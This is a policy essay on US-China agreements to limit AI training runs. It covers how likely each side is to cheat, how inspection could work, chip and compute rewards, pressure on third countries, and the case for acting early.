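A government that stopped training its most powerful models would fear above all that its rival had secretly continued. Suppose that a government values a pause that both sides keep at 10 points, compared with carrying on as before. If it pauses and the rival cheats, it loses 40 points. If q is the chance that the rival cheats, the pause is worth accepting only when:

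10 × (1 − q) − 40 × q > 0

So q must be below 20 percent. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 10 points, the government could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how early detection can partly replace trust. Keeping chips and staff ready to resume work can do the same, but a state that can restart within days can also leave the agreement that quickly.

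It would also fear for its secrets, which is a reason to start with commercial data centres.

The fear of growing demands is harder to answer, because better algorithms would give inspectors and safety experts a reason to keep lowering the limit on training. A state that had accepted a limit of 10^26 operations might soon have to defend its right to train even at 10^25. The parties could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance how often to review the limit and requiring both governments' consent to any change. That would protect each side from surprises but also let either block a necessary reduction.

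China has a further reason to doubt that accepting limits would free it from US chip controls, much as Saddam Hussein complained that he would have sanctions with or without inspectors. The United States says the controls keep sensitive technology from being used against its security, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. Both arguments would still apply if China limited its training runs. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten the controls further.

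The United States could tie one export control to one AI limit. For example, it could license a fixed amount of rented computing power for every three months in which inspectors confirmed that China had kept to a ceiling. At present, the disputes over AI, chips and tariffs are closely connected. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent run the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, and the Treasury helped direct the newest chip rule. This lets them trade a concession on AI for one on chips or tariffs, but a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks.

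An American promise would also have to outlast the president who made it, and China has seen one president leave the Iran deal that another negotiated. American companies cannot make the promise more reliable, because they need a government licence to sell the chips.

### Whether China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue that the United States should not sign any agreement to limit AI. They think China wants limits because it intends to break them. They expect American courts to make American companies obey, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

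Skeptics add that inspectors could never see enough. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inventory would not show which. Even perfect detection might not help, because states may not act on the violations they find, a problem Fred Iklé described in 1961. After the First World War, the other signatories of the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating its limits but did nothing effective about it.

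Their strongest argument is the difference between the two legal systems. A whistleblower in California can call lawyers, newspapers and a senator, while one in China would take a far greater risk. An agreement could therefore be easier to verify in the United States than in China even under identical rules, and American intelligence agencies would have to make up some of the difference.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China's intentions is weaker, because it comes mostly from trade agreements, where breaking a promise rarely makes the other side more dangerous. They also cite chip smuggling and rented foreign computing power, but these evade American rules that China never accepted. The Soviet Union was at least as closed as China is, and inspectors still confirmed that it had destroyed 1,846 missiles. But the Soviets did not disclose the SS-23s they had sent to their allies, so Dodge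 and Hochberg are right that a closed state may hide things even under an agreement it wants.

In the example above, they would put q close to 100 percent. No pause makes sense at that level, however good the inspectors are. A reader who puts it at 30 or 40 percent should care much more about how quickly inspectors could detect a forbidden run. China's behaviour in small matters might help narrow this range. Promptly reporting an embarrassing AI incident through the new channel, for instance, would be some evidence against a plan to cheat, though a government could be honest about small things to gain trust it could exploit later.

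Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them, and rented computing power, while developing AI as fast as possible. This does not require China's consent. But by their own account current enforcement is leaky, and a faster race would do nothing to prevent the accidents that worry both governments.

### Chips, markets and other rewards

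Rewards could make a limit more attractive, but the most obvious one would make it harder to keep:

| Reward | Who could offer it | How they could withdraw it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The United States and allied suppliers | Stop further sales | Delivered chips add to the computing power that inspectors must watch |
| Rented computing power | Any state with large data centres | Cut off the customer | The customer knows it could lose access overnight |
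| Lower tariffs | Any large trading partner | Raise them again | Other trade disputes may interfere |
| Finished AI models | Companies, with their governments' consent | End online access | The recipient keeps any copy it has downloaded |

North Korea burned the fuel oil it received under the Agreed Framework, but chips keep working for years. A state rewarded with 30,000 Nvidia H200s could use them to finish the forbidden training run from the previous section's example in about 96 days. The United States could not stop the run by withholding spare parts or new chips.

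Rented computing power avoids this problem because the chips stay with the owner, who can also record how the customer uses them. But the owner could cut off access without notice, so the customer would be unwise to rely on it, just as oil buyers could not plan around the licence that the US Treasury cancelled after sixteen days. A contract with a fixed notice period would be worth more to the customer, although it would also give a customer that was cheating time to use the machines.

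Ordinary chip sales would probably be a weak reward for China. It can already buy the H200 under licence, and Bessent says it has ordered few because it is building its own industry. Trump also calls selling less advanced chips "a good thing" in itself (CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). To influence China, he would probably have to offer better chips or more rented computing power. Many members of Congress think the current controls are too weak, and the House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

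Lower tariffs, offered as a reward for accepting AI limits, would not add any computing power. But the September summit also produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade, which neither side made conditional on AI limits (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). If one government later demanded AI limits in return for those same reductions, the other would resent having to earn them again.

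Sharing the benefits of AI has a nuclear precedent. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries nuclear technology for civilian use. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained staff later helped weapons programmes. They take this as a warning that shared AI would spread dangerous abilities. (A note says that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing this argument.)

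The warning is fair for chips and downloadable models. It is less convincing for nuclear power as a whole, because Nicholas Miller found that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons. Giving a state access to a medical AI model that runs in a foreign data centre would carry less risk than shipping it chips, but the state would also benefit less.

### Pressing a third state

The lessons of Libya, Syria and Iran apply more directly if the United States and China accept a limit and another country does not. For example, a middle-sized country might let a company train a model above the limit. If that country imported its chips and could not veto action against it, Washington and Beijing could threaten to cut off its chip supply and its trade, and promise to end the pressure if it closed the project.

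The United States already has some of the means to do this. Under a rule of 16 November 2026, its exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must check who ultimately owns their immediate customer. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the United States thinks these chips are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere.

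The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used in the previous section, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations and 39 days to complete one of 10^24. The rule would therefore cover any rented site able to do a very large run quickly, but it would not cover every site that could break a strict limit.

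Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and trade blacklisting. Singapore and Malaysia say they are investigating whether servers or chips were sent on elsewhere. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use. Both governments have much to lose in trade with the United States and little reason to protect a smuggler. Miller found that the threat of sanctions mostly deters states before they start, which suggests that a chip cut-off would work best on countries in this position.

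But this is an American rule that restricts China, so it gives China no reason to help enforce it, as a common limit would. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. If one of these countries broke the limit, China might protect it, as Russia protected Syria, or might help persuade it to comply, as Russia did with Bashar al-Assad in 2013.

Both powers would still have to make a demand the country could meet. If they insisted on proof that nobody had kept a copy of the model, the country could never satisfy them and would have the same problem as Iraq. They would do better to demand that it hand over or seal the chips and let inspectors interview the staff.

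The country would also ask why it should stop when the United States and China had kept their own models. The NPT's members have argued about a similar inequality since 1970, because the treaty lets five of them keep nuclear weapons, though most accepted it. The two governments would have a much better answer if they had limited themselves first, and almost none if they were still building what they asked others to forgo.

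### The case for acting early

Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Delay would also weaken the rewards and threats described here. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over the inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years. They want to use that time to stay ahead of China, but an offer of chips, or a threat to withhold them, will also have the most influence in a negotiation during that period.

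Opposition to limits may also grow as governments and companies commit to AI. A government that has built its army's plans around a certain kind of model will find it harder to give up than one that has not. Companies that have spent heavily on the data centres to train it will have more reason to lobby against a limit.

Governments that act early might ban the wrong thing or leave out inspection because the threat still seems remote. An early AI treaty without inspectors could fail as the biological weapons treaty did in South Africa, and could also make governments less willing to negotiate a better one.

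For now, the two governments could make companies report serious incidents and keep records of where advanced chips go, even without agreeing on any limits. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The records would help future inspectors, as South Africa's logbooks did. Those logbooks were useful only because workers had kept them for years before anyone planned to disarm.
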